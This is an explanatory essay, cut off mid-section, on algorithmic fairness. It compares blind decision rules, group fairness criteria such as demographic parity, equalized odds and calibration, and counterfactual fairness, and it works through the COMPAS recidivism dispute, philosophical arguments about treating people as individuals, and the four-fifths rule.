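# Should a Fair AI Ignore Gender, Race and Other Protected Traits? Blind Rules, Group Fairness and Merit

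## The question, the basic terms and the COMPAS dispute

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how computer programs that score people treat the groups those people belong to. Banks use such programs to estimate who will repay a loan, courts to estimate who will commit another crime, and employers to sort job applications. Law or ordinary morality limits how much a person's sex, race, religion, age or disability may count in these decisions, and such characteristics are usually called protected traits. People disagree about how a fair program would handle these traits, and part of the disagreement is mathematical.

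An employer has 2,000 job applicants but time to interview only 1,000, so it uses a tool to choose them. What would a fair tool do about a protected trait such as sex?

An AI could ignore the protected trait. Under this rule, called blindness, two applicants who differ only in that trait get the same decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write the rule as d(x) = d(x′), where d is the decision and x and x′ are any two applications that agree on every unprotected item. Legal scholars call this anti-classification, and computer scientists often call it fairness through unawareness. In this basic form, the rule excludes only the trait itself, so a tool still counts as blind if it uses proxies, such as a first name or postcode that can reveal sex or race.

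Or the tool could make outcomes more equal between groups. Perhaps men and women should get interviews at the same rate, or it may be enough that the tool overlooks capable women no more often than capable men. Those are different demands, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from people arguing without realizing that they have different ones in mind.

Or the tool could judge each applicant as accurately as the available information allows, without aiming for a particular mix of groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a version of this, in which the tool makes the best estimates it can, using protected traits where they help, and then applies one cut-off to everybody. Using those traits makes it different from a blind tool, though the two can look alike. Suppose a two-year gap in a CV usually means childcare when the applicant is a woman, and more often means a lost job when the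 applicant is a man. The most accurate estimate treats the gap differently by sex, which a blind tool cannot do.

### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Most of these tools work in two steps. First, a model gives each application a score, which is the estimated probability of the outcome of interest. Here, that outcome is the applicant succeeding in the job. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. For example, an employer might interview everyone who scores 60% or above and reject the rest. The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome.

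Because the tool can make mistakes, applicants fall into four groups. A true positive is someone the tool selects who would succeed, and a false positive is someone it selects who would fail. A false negative is someone it rejects who would succeed, and a true negative is someone it rejects who would fail. "Positive" means only that the model predicts the outcome in question, so when that outcome is crime, a positive prediction counts against the person.

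Now give the employer two groups of 1,000 applicants each.

| | Group A: would succeed | Group A: would fail | Group B: would succeed | Group B: would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selects | 480 | 120 | 320 | 80 |
| Tool rejects | 120 | 280 | 80 | 520 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 400 | 600 |

No real employer could fill in this table, because a firm almost never learns how the people it rejected would have done. But if we assume that all eight numbers are known, most of the proposed standards of fairness are different fractions calculated from them.

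| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (would succeed, out of all) | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate (selected, out of all) | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate (selected, out of those who would succeed) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (selected, out of those who would fail) | 30% | 13.3% |
| Precision (would succeed, out of those selected) | 80% | 80% |
| Missed talent (would succeed, out of those rejected) | 30% | 13.3% |
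| Overall accuracy (right decisions, out of all) | 76% | 84% |

So is this tool fair?

### The criteria, read off the table

Some notation makes the standards exact. Let G be the applicant's group, S the score, Y = 1 if the applicant would succeed and 0 if not, and D = 1 if the tool selects the applicant and 0 if not. In a probability, the bar means "given that", and the condition after it limits which applicants are counted, so P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the tool selects an applicant from group A.

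**Equal selection rates**, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, means P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The tool fails this standard because it selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The idea behind the standard is that the people who receive a benefit should resemble the people who applied for it. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* sets out the usual objection, which is that even a tool with perfect foresight would fail whenever base rates differ. In our example, such a tool would select exactly the 600 people in group A and the 400 in group B who would succeed, so its selection rates would also be 60% and 40%.

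**Equal error rates**, or equalized odds, means P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), both for y = 1 and for y = 0. People who would turn out the same should have the same chance of being selected. The tool meets the condition for y = 1, which on its own is called equal opportunity, because a capable applicant has an 80% chance of an interview in either group. It fails the condition for y = 0, because an applicant who would be bad at the job gets an interview 30% of the time in group A and 13.3% of the time in group B. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, so group B has the complaint here.

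**Equal precision**, or predictive parity, means P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). The tool passes. Of those it selects, 80% would succeed in each group, and an interviewer has no reason to be warier of one group's candidates than of the other's. The rejected pile is another matter. In group A, 30% of the rejects would have succeeded, and in group B only 13.3%, so on this measure it is group A that has the complaint. (The figures match the false positive rates only because this tool happens to make as many false positives as false negatives in each group.)

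**Calibration within groups** concerns the score rather than the decision. It requires that, for every score s, P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s. For example, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% should succeed in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker form that drops the "= s", so people with the same score must succeed at the same rate in both groups, but that rate need not equal the score.

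Calibration is easy to confuse with equal precision. We can't tell from our table whether the model is calibrated, because the table doesn't show the scores. Suppose the model gives only three scores, 80%, 50% and 10%, and the employer's threshold is 60%. In group A, 600 people score 80%, 200 score 50% and 200 score 10%. In group B, the numbers are 400, 50 and 550. If each score matches the share of people who would succeed in both groups, the model is perfectly calibrated and produces all eight numbers in the table. Now suppose the employer lowers the threshold to 40%. Group A has 800 people selected, of whom 580 would succeed, a precision of 72.5%. Group B has 450 selected, of whom 345 would succeed, a precision of 76.7%. The scores are still perfectly calibrated, but precision is no longer equal. This is Chouldechova's point that calibration does not guarantee equal precision at a given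 threshold. Precision also depends on how each group's scores are distributed on either side of the threshold.

Error rates have counterparts for scores. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* lists **balance for the positive class**, under which people who would succeed have the same average score in each group, and **balance for the negative class**, which requires the same for people who would fail. With the scores just given, applicants who would succeed average about 73% in group A and 69% in group B. The gap is wider among those who would fail, who average 41% in group A and 21% in group B. A perfectly calibrated score can therefore be higher on average for one group's weak applicants than for the other's.

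Much of the technical literature groups fairness criteria under three headings. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, define independence as the score having the same distribution in both groups, which means equal selection rates at every threshold. Separation requires the score to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same true outcome, which means equal error rates at every threshold. Sufficiency means that a given score goes with the same chance of the outcome in both groups, and calibration is the special case where that chance equals the score.

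The table doesn't show whether the tool is blind to group membership. A tool that has never seen the group label could produce these numbers, and so could one that adds points for belonging to group A. To find out, someone has to inspect the inputs, or change the trait on an application and run it again. The counts also don't show whether these are the most accurate estimates anyone could make. Of the three answers to the interview question, only the middle one, parity between groups, can be checked by an outsider from results alone. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* counts this as part of the appeal of such measures, since the workings of a commercial tool are often secret. Auditors still tend to work from results. According to Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, standard practice is to pick a measure such as selection rates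 or true positive rates, compute the gap on a test set and compare it with a fixed limit.

### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

These definitions became famous through a case about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a criminal risk-assessment product of the company Northpointe, now trading as equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when the police booked them into jail. The software then scored them from 1 to 10 for risk of reoffending, of violence and of failing to appear in court. COMPAS labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

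The 137 questions covered prior arrests, work, housing, drug use and friends' criminal behaviour, but not race. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret. As far as outsiders could tell, COMPAS was blind to race in the plain sense of the word, but this did not settle the dispute.

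In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published its investigation, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which began with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, and had a record of juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS scored Borden 8 and Prater 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

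Two cases prove very little about a formula that scored thousands of people, and you could find a pair like this for any fallible tool, so the argument depends on the statistics. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where they came from. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county scored in 2013 and 2014, kept those at the pretrial stage, and matched them to later criminal records. For the error rates, they used 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because Northpointe's manual described both as drawing more interest from supervision agencies. They defined "reoffending" as being arrested again for a new offence.

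The following figures come from ProPublica's counts, with the shares worked out from them where it did not print them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Labelled higher risk | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Labelled higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| The same people, out of all who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
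| The same people, out of all labelled higher risk | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Labelled low risk, out of all who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica pointed to the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled lower risk. Both kinds of error favoured white defendants, and Angwin and colleagues concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

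Northpointe reanalysed the data and rejected the charge in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. Its standard was equal precision, and among defendants whom COMPAS labelled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Others made a related argument from calibration. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who said they were not endorsing COMPAS, compared rearrest rates at each risk level in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. The rates were 29% for white and 35% for Black defendants at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) found that among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. The rates don't match perfectly, especially at low risk, but where they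 differ, Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label. You would expect the opposite if the software had been inflating Black defendants' scores.

Both sides are reading the data correctly but measuring different things, which is now the textbook account, as in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Each side counts the 805 Black and 349 white defendants in the middle of the table, whom COMPAS flagged and who did not reoffend. ProPublica divides each number by all defendants of that race who did not reoffend, and gets 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe in effect divides each number by all defendants of that race whom COMPAS flagged, and gets 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants.

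The two fractions matter to different people. A judge knows the label but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the useful number is the chance of a new offence given the label. For a defendant who won't reoffend, the number that matters is the chance of being labelled high risk anyway. ProPublica made this argument in its reply to the company, saying that the test may serve its customers, who are mainly judges, and still look very different to the defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

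The fractions differ because the groups have different base rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain that if a label means the same chance of rearrest for everyone, and one group has a higher rearrest rate, then a larger share of that group must carry the higher-risk label. Some people with that label will never reoffend, so a larger share of that group's harmless members carry it too. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that by the end of the year, four teams of researchers working separately had shown that the problem was not specific to COMPAS. Chouldechova also reinterpreted the scores in the Broward data so that the errors fell equally on both groups. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so the label no longer meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

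Several other objections raised in 2016 turned out to matter less. Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had grouped medium-risk scores with high ones. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, the gap in false positives grew to about three to one, and Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at the stricter cut-off. Northpointe said that ProPublica had neglected base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered with a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history who had the same later record of reoffending. Because the regression compares the scores of people with the same later outcomes, it is the error-rate comparison with more controls. It cannot refute someone who judges fairness by whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate.

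Two problems with the data are more serious. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding survives, but the precision figures of 63% and 59% are too high because they depend on the overall rate. The second problem would remain even in a corrected dataset. Both sides used rearrest to measure reoffending, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests for the same conduct. If so, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a score can be calibrated to arrests while overstating Black defendants' risk of crime.

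Broward County told ProPublica that it had changed nothing in how it used the scores.

Test designers had run into the same conflict half a century earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts how the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 set off a search for a definition of a fair school or hiring test. By 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington had proved that two leading definitions were incompatible except in special cases. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates and Robert Linn set out equal precision. Work on such definitions nearly stopped after 1976, with no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

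## The case for ignoring protected traits

Many people think a fair AI is one that ignores sex and race. Ignoring them can mean at least three things, and a tool that meets one of these standards can fail another.

### Three ways to ignore a trait

The simplest version of ignoring a protected trait is the basic rule d(x) = d(x′), which requires the same decision for applications that differ only in that trait. Leaving the trait out of the inputs is enough to satisfy this rule.

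A stricter version leaves out proxies as well. An application can be written as (g, p, w), where g is the trait, p is the information that gives it away, and w is everything else. The plain rule lets the tool use p and w, while the stricter rule allows only w. According to *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021), most people who write about algorithms assume that the trait itself must be left out, and argue mainly about whether that is enough. Deciding what belongs in p is hard. A first name clearly does, but a degree subject or a gap in a CV carries some information about sex and may also be relevant to the job.

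Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a third version, which changes the trait in the person's life rather than on the form. A decision is fair to someone if that person would have received the same decision in a world where they belonged to a different group. Other things on the form might differ in that world too, because race can affect where people live and study. For a person in group g with application x, the condition is

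P(D(g) = 1 | X = x, G = g) = P(D(g′) = 1 | X = x, G = g),

where D(g′) is the decision the tool would have made about this same person had their group been g′.

Working this out requires a causal model, a set of equations for how the trait and some unobserved background facts produce everything on the form. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

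Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to group A. Ana is in group A, Ben is in group B, and both have a taste for red of 5. The calculation for Ana has three steps:

1. Infer the background fact from what the insurer can see. Ana's aggression is 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change her group from A to B.
3. Recompute the form. Her taste for red would have been 3.

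A blind insurer that prices on taste for red fails the test of counterfactual fairness, because it charges Ana as a 5 but would have charged her as a 3 had she been born into group B. An insurer that subtracts 2 for members of group A passes, because it charges Ana as a 3 in either case. But this second insurer has to ask for her race, and it breaks the plain blindness rule d(x) = d(x′) by charging Ana less than Ben even though their forms differ only in race. So a company sometimes has to choose between blindness and counterfactual fairness, because the second is not just a stricter form of the first.

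Counterfactual fairness is easy to confuse with the plain rule of ignoring protected traits. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, illustrates counterfactual fairness with a loan decision that stays the same when the applicant's race changes and all other attributes stay constant, but that example describes the plain rule.

The safest way to satisfy the causal definition is to use only facts that the trait did not cause. A typical form contains few such facts, so Kusner and colleagues estimated hidden ones. They used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. In one version, they assumed that a hidden quantity, "knowledge", affects both sets of grades and the exam scores, and that race and sex affect these three measures but not knowledge. They then predicted first-year grades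 from the estimate of knowledge alone. The typical prediction error was 0.873 for a model that included race and sex, 0.894 for a blind model that left them out, and 0.929 for the model that used estimated knowledge. A version with stronger assumptions had an error of 0.918. If their causal model is right, the blind model's predictions were not counterfactually fair with respect to race.

That "if" matters because the researchers assumed that knowledge has the same distribution in every group, so their method treats every average racial gap in scores as something to subtract. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), a group that includes the same four researchers, explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that such assumptions are generally untestable. Different equations can fit all the available data, even data from experiments, and still give different answers about what would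 have happened to a particular person. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which imagined worlds count and how close they are to ours. For example, they must decide whether Ana would still have the same parents or live on the same street. Kusner and colleagues answer that a change of race is shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which researchers can make, as when they randomize the names on job applications.

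A blind tool can select two groups at equal rates without aiming to, which may surprise people who like blindness because it doesn't aim at a particular mix of groups. This happens when the tool relies only on background facts that have the same distribution in both groups. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly the same. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this. It defends counterfactual fairness as a refusal to treat outcomes as inevitable, while granting that an applicant from the disadvantaged group may still be less likely to graduate.

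### The arguments for blindness

The most familiar argument is that a decision-maker should judge people as individuals, not by the average of a group they belong to. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes an ambitious young woman whose prospective employer expects women to leave work to raise children. She has never considered doing so and tells the employer, "Don't judge me by my group!" The US Supreme Court has often given a similar reason for distrusting racial classifications. Eidelson (2020) notes in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that this argument is distinctive because it identifies a wrong to a particular person every time someone uses the trait. Other arguments, such as the fear that racial categories divide society, support blindness more as a precaution.

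Another argument is that nobody should be disadvantaged by something they didn't choose. Loftus and colleagues consider it intuitively unfair when factors outside people's control lead to different outcomes for them. But this argument supports doing more than leaving protected traits off the form, because Ana didn't choose her race and the blind insurer still charges her for it.

The same goes for the well-known 1973 graduate admissions at Berkeley, which Loftus and colleagues revisit. The university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more women applied to the most selective departments. Departments that never saw an applicant's sex could have produced the same figures. The women chose where to apply, but that choice was influenced by an upbringing and social expectations they had not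 chosen. Someone who objects to all disadvantages from unchosen traits has to object to those influences as well, and perhaps to rewarding natural talent, which nobody chooses either. Anyone who wants only to remove protected traits from the application form therefore needs a reason for going no further.

A third argument is that once racial preferences are allowed, no clear principle limits them. The American writer Coleman Hughes defends colour-blindness in *The End of Race Politics* (2024). In *Coleman Hughes on the New Racism* (2024), Hughes describes it as a duty to "treat people without regard to race", in public policy and in private life. The scholar Ibram X. Kendi, by contrast, defends present discrimination as a remedy for past discrimination. In a WBUR radio interview, *Can 'colorblindness' lead to equality in America?* (2024), Hughes objects that Kendi's philosophy has "no internal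 limiting principle". Hughes asks why, if past exclusion justifies racial preferences, Black citizens should not get two votes each to make up for the centuries when they had none.

This seems too hasty as an argument about politics, because people can let race count in hiring and still insist on one vote each. The worry is more serious for software. A model that receives race as an input will use it in whichever direction the training data favour, and that direction can change when the company retrains the model. Even Nyarko and colleagues, who are sceptical of strict blindness, warn that abandoning it could allow deliberate discrimination.

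Finally, the plain rule is easy to state and check. Changing the trait and rerunning the application requires no data on how rejected applicants would have done, and no theory of how race affects people's lives. But the version that is easiest to check is also the weakest, because a company that wants to discriminate can pass the test by using postcodes instead of the trait.

### Does a blind tool judge people as individuals?

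Every score is a generalisation from other people's outcomes. A credit model with no data on race still bases its prediction that a borrower will default on the defaults of other people with a similar income and payment history. Liu and Liang (2020) quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote that what looks like individualized analysis "is simply an aggregate of stereotypes". An employer that ignores a young woman's sex will still judge her by what happened with other people who had her degree and exam results. The case for ignoring protected traits therefore has to explain why generalising from sex is worse than generalising from a degree.

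Most philosophers who have tried to define treating someone as an individual have not concluded that it means ignoring protected traits. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, which Munch and Knudsen quote in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, is that you treat someone as an individual if and only if you use all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. By that standard, a blind tool fails whenever the trait is informative. An employer who read the two-year CV gap the same way for women and men would be treating them less as individuals than one who took gender into account.

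Eidelson objects that this turns a complaint about disrespect into a general duty to be careful with evidence. On Eidelson's account, people are individuals in the morally important sense because they shape their own lives, so respecting someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to the evidence of their choices. A shopkeeper who sees only "a Black man" at the door, and ignores how the man dresses and behaves, wrongs him in this way. But the account doesn't require anyone to leave out true and relevant facts. Leaving out race can even lead to misjudging a person's choices. If teachers mark Black students down, the same grade is evidence of better work when it belongs to a Black student, and a tool that doesn't use race will underrate that student.

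Munch and Knudsen think Eidelson is wrong to focus on autonomy, because wrongly locking someone up violates their autonomy without necessarily treating them as a mere member of a group. They focus on agency instead, and say that we fail to treat people as individuals when we judge them by a social category such as race without evidence of their own beliefs, desires and intentions. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) argues that no reading of "failing to treat someone as an individual" gives an adequate theory of when stereotyping is wrong.

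On either Eidelson's view or Munch and Knudsen's, the individuality argument counts against a tool that relies on race and neglects the person's record. It is much weaker against a tool that uses race alongside fifty other facts, many of them about what the person has done. Shin (2016) similarly argues that the rules on individual treatment in American discrimination law do not require blindness to groups.

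Protected traits might also be special because of their social meaning. Eidelson compares sorting people by race to raising a middle finger, which is an insult only because people take it as one. Given the history of race in America, official sorting by race may express contempt even when it does no deeper wrong. This is a reason for blindness, but its force depends on the trait and the setting. Few patients feel insulted when a doctor enters their age into a risk calculator. Eidelson thinks that a court enforcing colour-blindness on this ground should do so with regret, because the convention that makes such sorting insulting may stand in the way of useful policies.

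Another answer is that the harm is repeated. If one lender marks people down for owning a certain brand of phone, they lose one loan. But almost every employer, lender and landlord knows a person's race and sex, so if they all use the group average, the same people lose out again and again. However, this is an argument about how groups end up, and the main opponents of blind rules make it too.

### Does blindness preserve disadvantage?

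Those opponents hold what legal scholars call the antisubordination view. As Nyarko and colleagues describe it, a policy is discriminatory if it worsens existing inequality between groups, even if it applies the same rule to everyone. Their example is a university that awards 20 points out of 100 to every applicant from an underrepresented minority. This is discrimination under the blind rule, whatever its purpose, but it may be acceptable under the antisubordination view because it reduces inequality.

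The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), which Eidelson cites, that having been unjustly treated as a member of a race matters, and that a government may legitimately take an interest in it. This gives a reason to consider race even though ancestry or skin colour may be irrelevant in itself. A blind tool uses data that reflect the results of that treatment, such as a worse school or a thinner credit history, but has no information about the cause.

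Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, brings in the work of the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who uses "colour-blind racism" for a set of habits that make racial inequality look reasonable without any open hostility:

- Abstract liberalism appeals to principles such as equal opportunity while leaving out who lacked opportunities in the past.
- Naturalization treats inequality as just the way things are, for example by putting segregated neighbourhoods down to people's preference for their own kind and forgetting the housing policies that helped create them.
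- Cultural racism blames the supposed failings of a minority's culture.
- Minimization admits that racism exists but denies that it still makes much difference.

Watson-Daniels urges researchers to notice when their work drops the racial context in these ways. A lender could easily drop it by treating postcode as a plain fact about risk. Still, pointing out this habit doesn't refute the argument. Someone who appeals to equal opportunity may be evading the history, but they may also know it well and think equal treatment is the right response.

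Hughes belongs in the second group. He replies that unequal outcomes do not prove unfair treatment, because groups differ in age, geography and culture. He adds that a preference cannot be purely a benefit when places are limited, because helping one group means turning away people from another. To address disadvantage, he would use policies based on class. These would disproportionately help Black and Hispanic Americans, who are more likely to be poor, without sorting anyone by race. Hughes credits this approach to Martin Luther King, but he goes too far in saying that King's specific policy proposals were never race-conscious. The philosopher Daniel Muñoz, in a generally sympathetic *Review of Coleman Hughes, The End of Race Politics* (2024), notes that King called for a preferential programme for Black Americans in early 1964, before shifting the emphasis to include poor white people.

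The class-based reply works better for governments than for companies or courts. A government can require blind lending and fight poverty through taxes and schools. A bank or a judge using a risk score mostly can't do that, so if the government doesn't act, the blind score preserves the old disadvantage. Separately, Muñoz objects that "Black" in America often refers to a community with its own culture and history, and that colour-blind politics would have people give up something they value. This objection has less force against blind software, since a lender can ignore race without asking anyone to give up their culture.

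### What people prefer when they hear about the costs

Public opinion can seem firmly in favour of blindness, depending a lot on the question. Muñoz reports that Hughes cites two American polls from February 2019. In one, 73% said race should not be a factor in college admissions, while in the other, 61% supported affirmative action programmes for racial minorities.

Nyarko and colleagues ran three randomized studies in 2020 to find the reasons for the preference. They recruited 1,009 Americans, representative of the population by sex, age and ethnicity, then 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers. Participants read about software that estimates how dangerous a defendant would be if released before trial. Half then chose between a tool that used race and one that ignored it, and the other half made the same choice about gender.

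In the first study, most participants who got no further information preferred the blind tool. On race, 90% preferred it and 76% strongly preferred it. On gender, 65% preferred it.

Another group first read a short passage summarizing an argument from experts. The race version said that police often arrest Black men for minor violations for which they let white men go, so three earlier arrests are a weaker sign of danger in a Black defendant, and a blind tool would overestimate the risk from Black defendants. The gender version made a similar point about women, who commit less violent crime. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the tool that uses the trait), average support rose to about zero for both race and gender. Computer scientists and lawyers shifted by similar amounts. An average near zero means that people were split or unsure, so after reading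 the passage, the group no longer shared the consensus for blindness but had not reached a consensus against it.

A larger group of 613 people saw the tools' release rates instead. The blind tool released half of the defendants in each group. The race-specific tool released between 30% and 70% of Black defendants, and its release rate for white defendants fell as the Black rate rose. Support for this tool rose with the share of Black defendants it released, and the gender version showed the same pattern. When the race-specific tool released fewer Black defendants than the blind one, people answered almost exactly like those who had not been given release rates. Nyarko and colleagues infer that most people assume by default that a tool that uses race will hurt Black defendants, and that many value blindness as a way to prevent this.

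That is probably one reason, but accuracy may be another. After reading in the passage that the blind tool gets the risk wrong, many of those who chose the race-specific tool said it would predict better. Only a handful mentioned releasing more Black defendants. The numbers, which did not cover accuracy, never raised support for using race as much as the passage did. An earlier survey of 100 online workers, which Nyarko and colleagues also describe, points the same way. In it, 21% thought it fair for such a tool to use race, and 42% did if race made the predictions more accurate. The passage also gave only one side of the argument, and nobody had to weigh any effect on public safety.

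Nyarko and colleagues suggest that officials build both versions of a tool and use the group-specific one only if it leaves the protected group better off. To guard against abuse, blindness could remain the default, with a high standard of evidence for any exception. This would provide the limit that Kendi's philosophy is said to lack, but Hughes would probably still object, because the rule would not allow a tool to use race or gender to correct an error against white defendants or men.

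## The case for equal results or equal error rates between groups

Blindness limits what information a tool may use. Many opponents of blindness care more about how the tool's decisions affect each group. Some want it to select the same share of every group. Others want its error rates to be the same in every group among people who would have the same outcome. These two demands rest on different arguments and have different drawbacks.

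### Equal selection rates

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) complain that people usually defend fairness measures by their mathematical properties and rarely state the moral assumptions behind them. For equal selection rates, those assumptions are mostly about base rates. In the hiring example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would succeed in the job. A supporter of equal selection rates can doubt those figures, or accept them and deny that they should decide who gets an interview.

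One argument for equal selection rates is that the records a tool relies on may be biased. Suppose 500 people in each group of 1,000 would do well in a job, but supervisors rate group A too generously and group B too harshly, so the firm's records show 600 good performers in A and 400 in B. A tool that follows the records will repeat the supervisors' mistake, and equal selection rates would undo it. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) cites a similar concern from the US Supreme Court. Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the law with figures showing that police arrested more young men than young women for drunk driving. Justice Brennan replied in 1976 that such figures could mislead, because police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home.

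Suppose the difference between groups is real but has an unjust cause. In one of Hellman's examples, prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board counts the abuse against them. The board has its facts right, but it harms these prisoners further because of a wrong that someone else did to them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. An employer does the same if it marks down applicants for a poor education that they got because of their race.

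McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, contrasts these arguments with the view that an algorithm should predict the world as it is, and that changing the world is someone else's job. McNamara doubts that either side will win, because the dispute is a version of the old debate about redistribution.

However, neither argument directly implies equal rates. If the true figures were 55% and 45%, equal rates would overcorrect the supervisors' mistake. And a group can have a claim to a remedy for past injustice, but that remedy need not be an equal share of interviews. Free training might help the group more.

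Interviewing equal numbers from each group can also reduce how many of the people interviewed would succeed. In the earlier example, the tool selects 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, all with scores of 80%, and 800 of them would succeed. To interview 500 from each group, the employer has to turn away 100 of those people in group A. Their places go to 50 people in group B with scores of 50% and 50 with scores of 10%, and the number who would succeed falls to 750. A capable applicant now has an 87.5% chance of an interview in group B and a 67% chance in group A. These figures hold only if the scores are right, which people who distrust the records deny.

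*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) adds that equal selection rates don't ensure that both groups are assessed with equal care. An employer could choose carefully from group A and at random from group B, and still select the same share of each. This can happen without ill will when the employer has little data on one of the groups.

### The four-fifths rule

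The four-fifths rule applies a loose version of this standard to American employers. It is a guideline from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group, and a ratio below 80% counts as evidence of adverse impact. Our tool selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so it fails the rule with a ratio of 40/60, or about 67%.

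To pass this rule with 1,000 interviews, the employer would have to move 45 places from group A to group B. It would then interview 555 people from group A and 445 from group B, a ratio of just over 80%. Based on the scores above, it would lose 13 or 14 successful candidates, compared with 50 under full equality. But a tool that predicted perfectly would still fail this rule, as well as strict equality.

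Software developers often treat the four-fifths rule as a test of whether a tool is legal. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it will often flag the wrong practices and miss others that deserve a closer look. For example, a shop that hired two of four men and one of four women would fail with a ratio of 50%, though hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. A landlord who accepted 96% of one group and 80% of another would pass with a ratio of 83%, despite rejecting the second group five times as often.

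### Equal chances for people who would succeed

Hardt and colleagues propose a narrower requirement called equal opportunity, under which people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default. A perfectly accurate tool meets both requirements, so in principle a company can become fairer just by predicting better.

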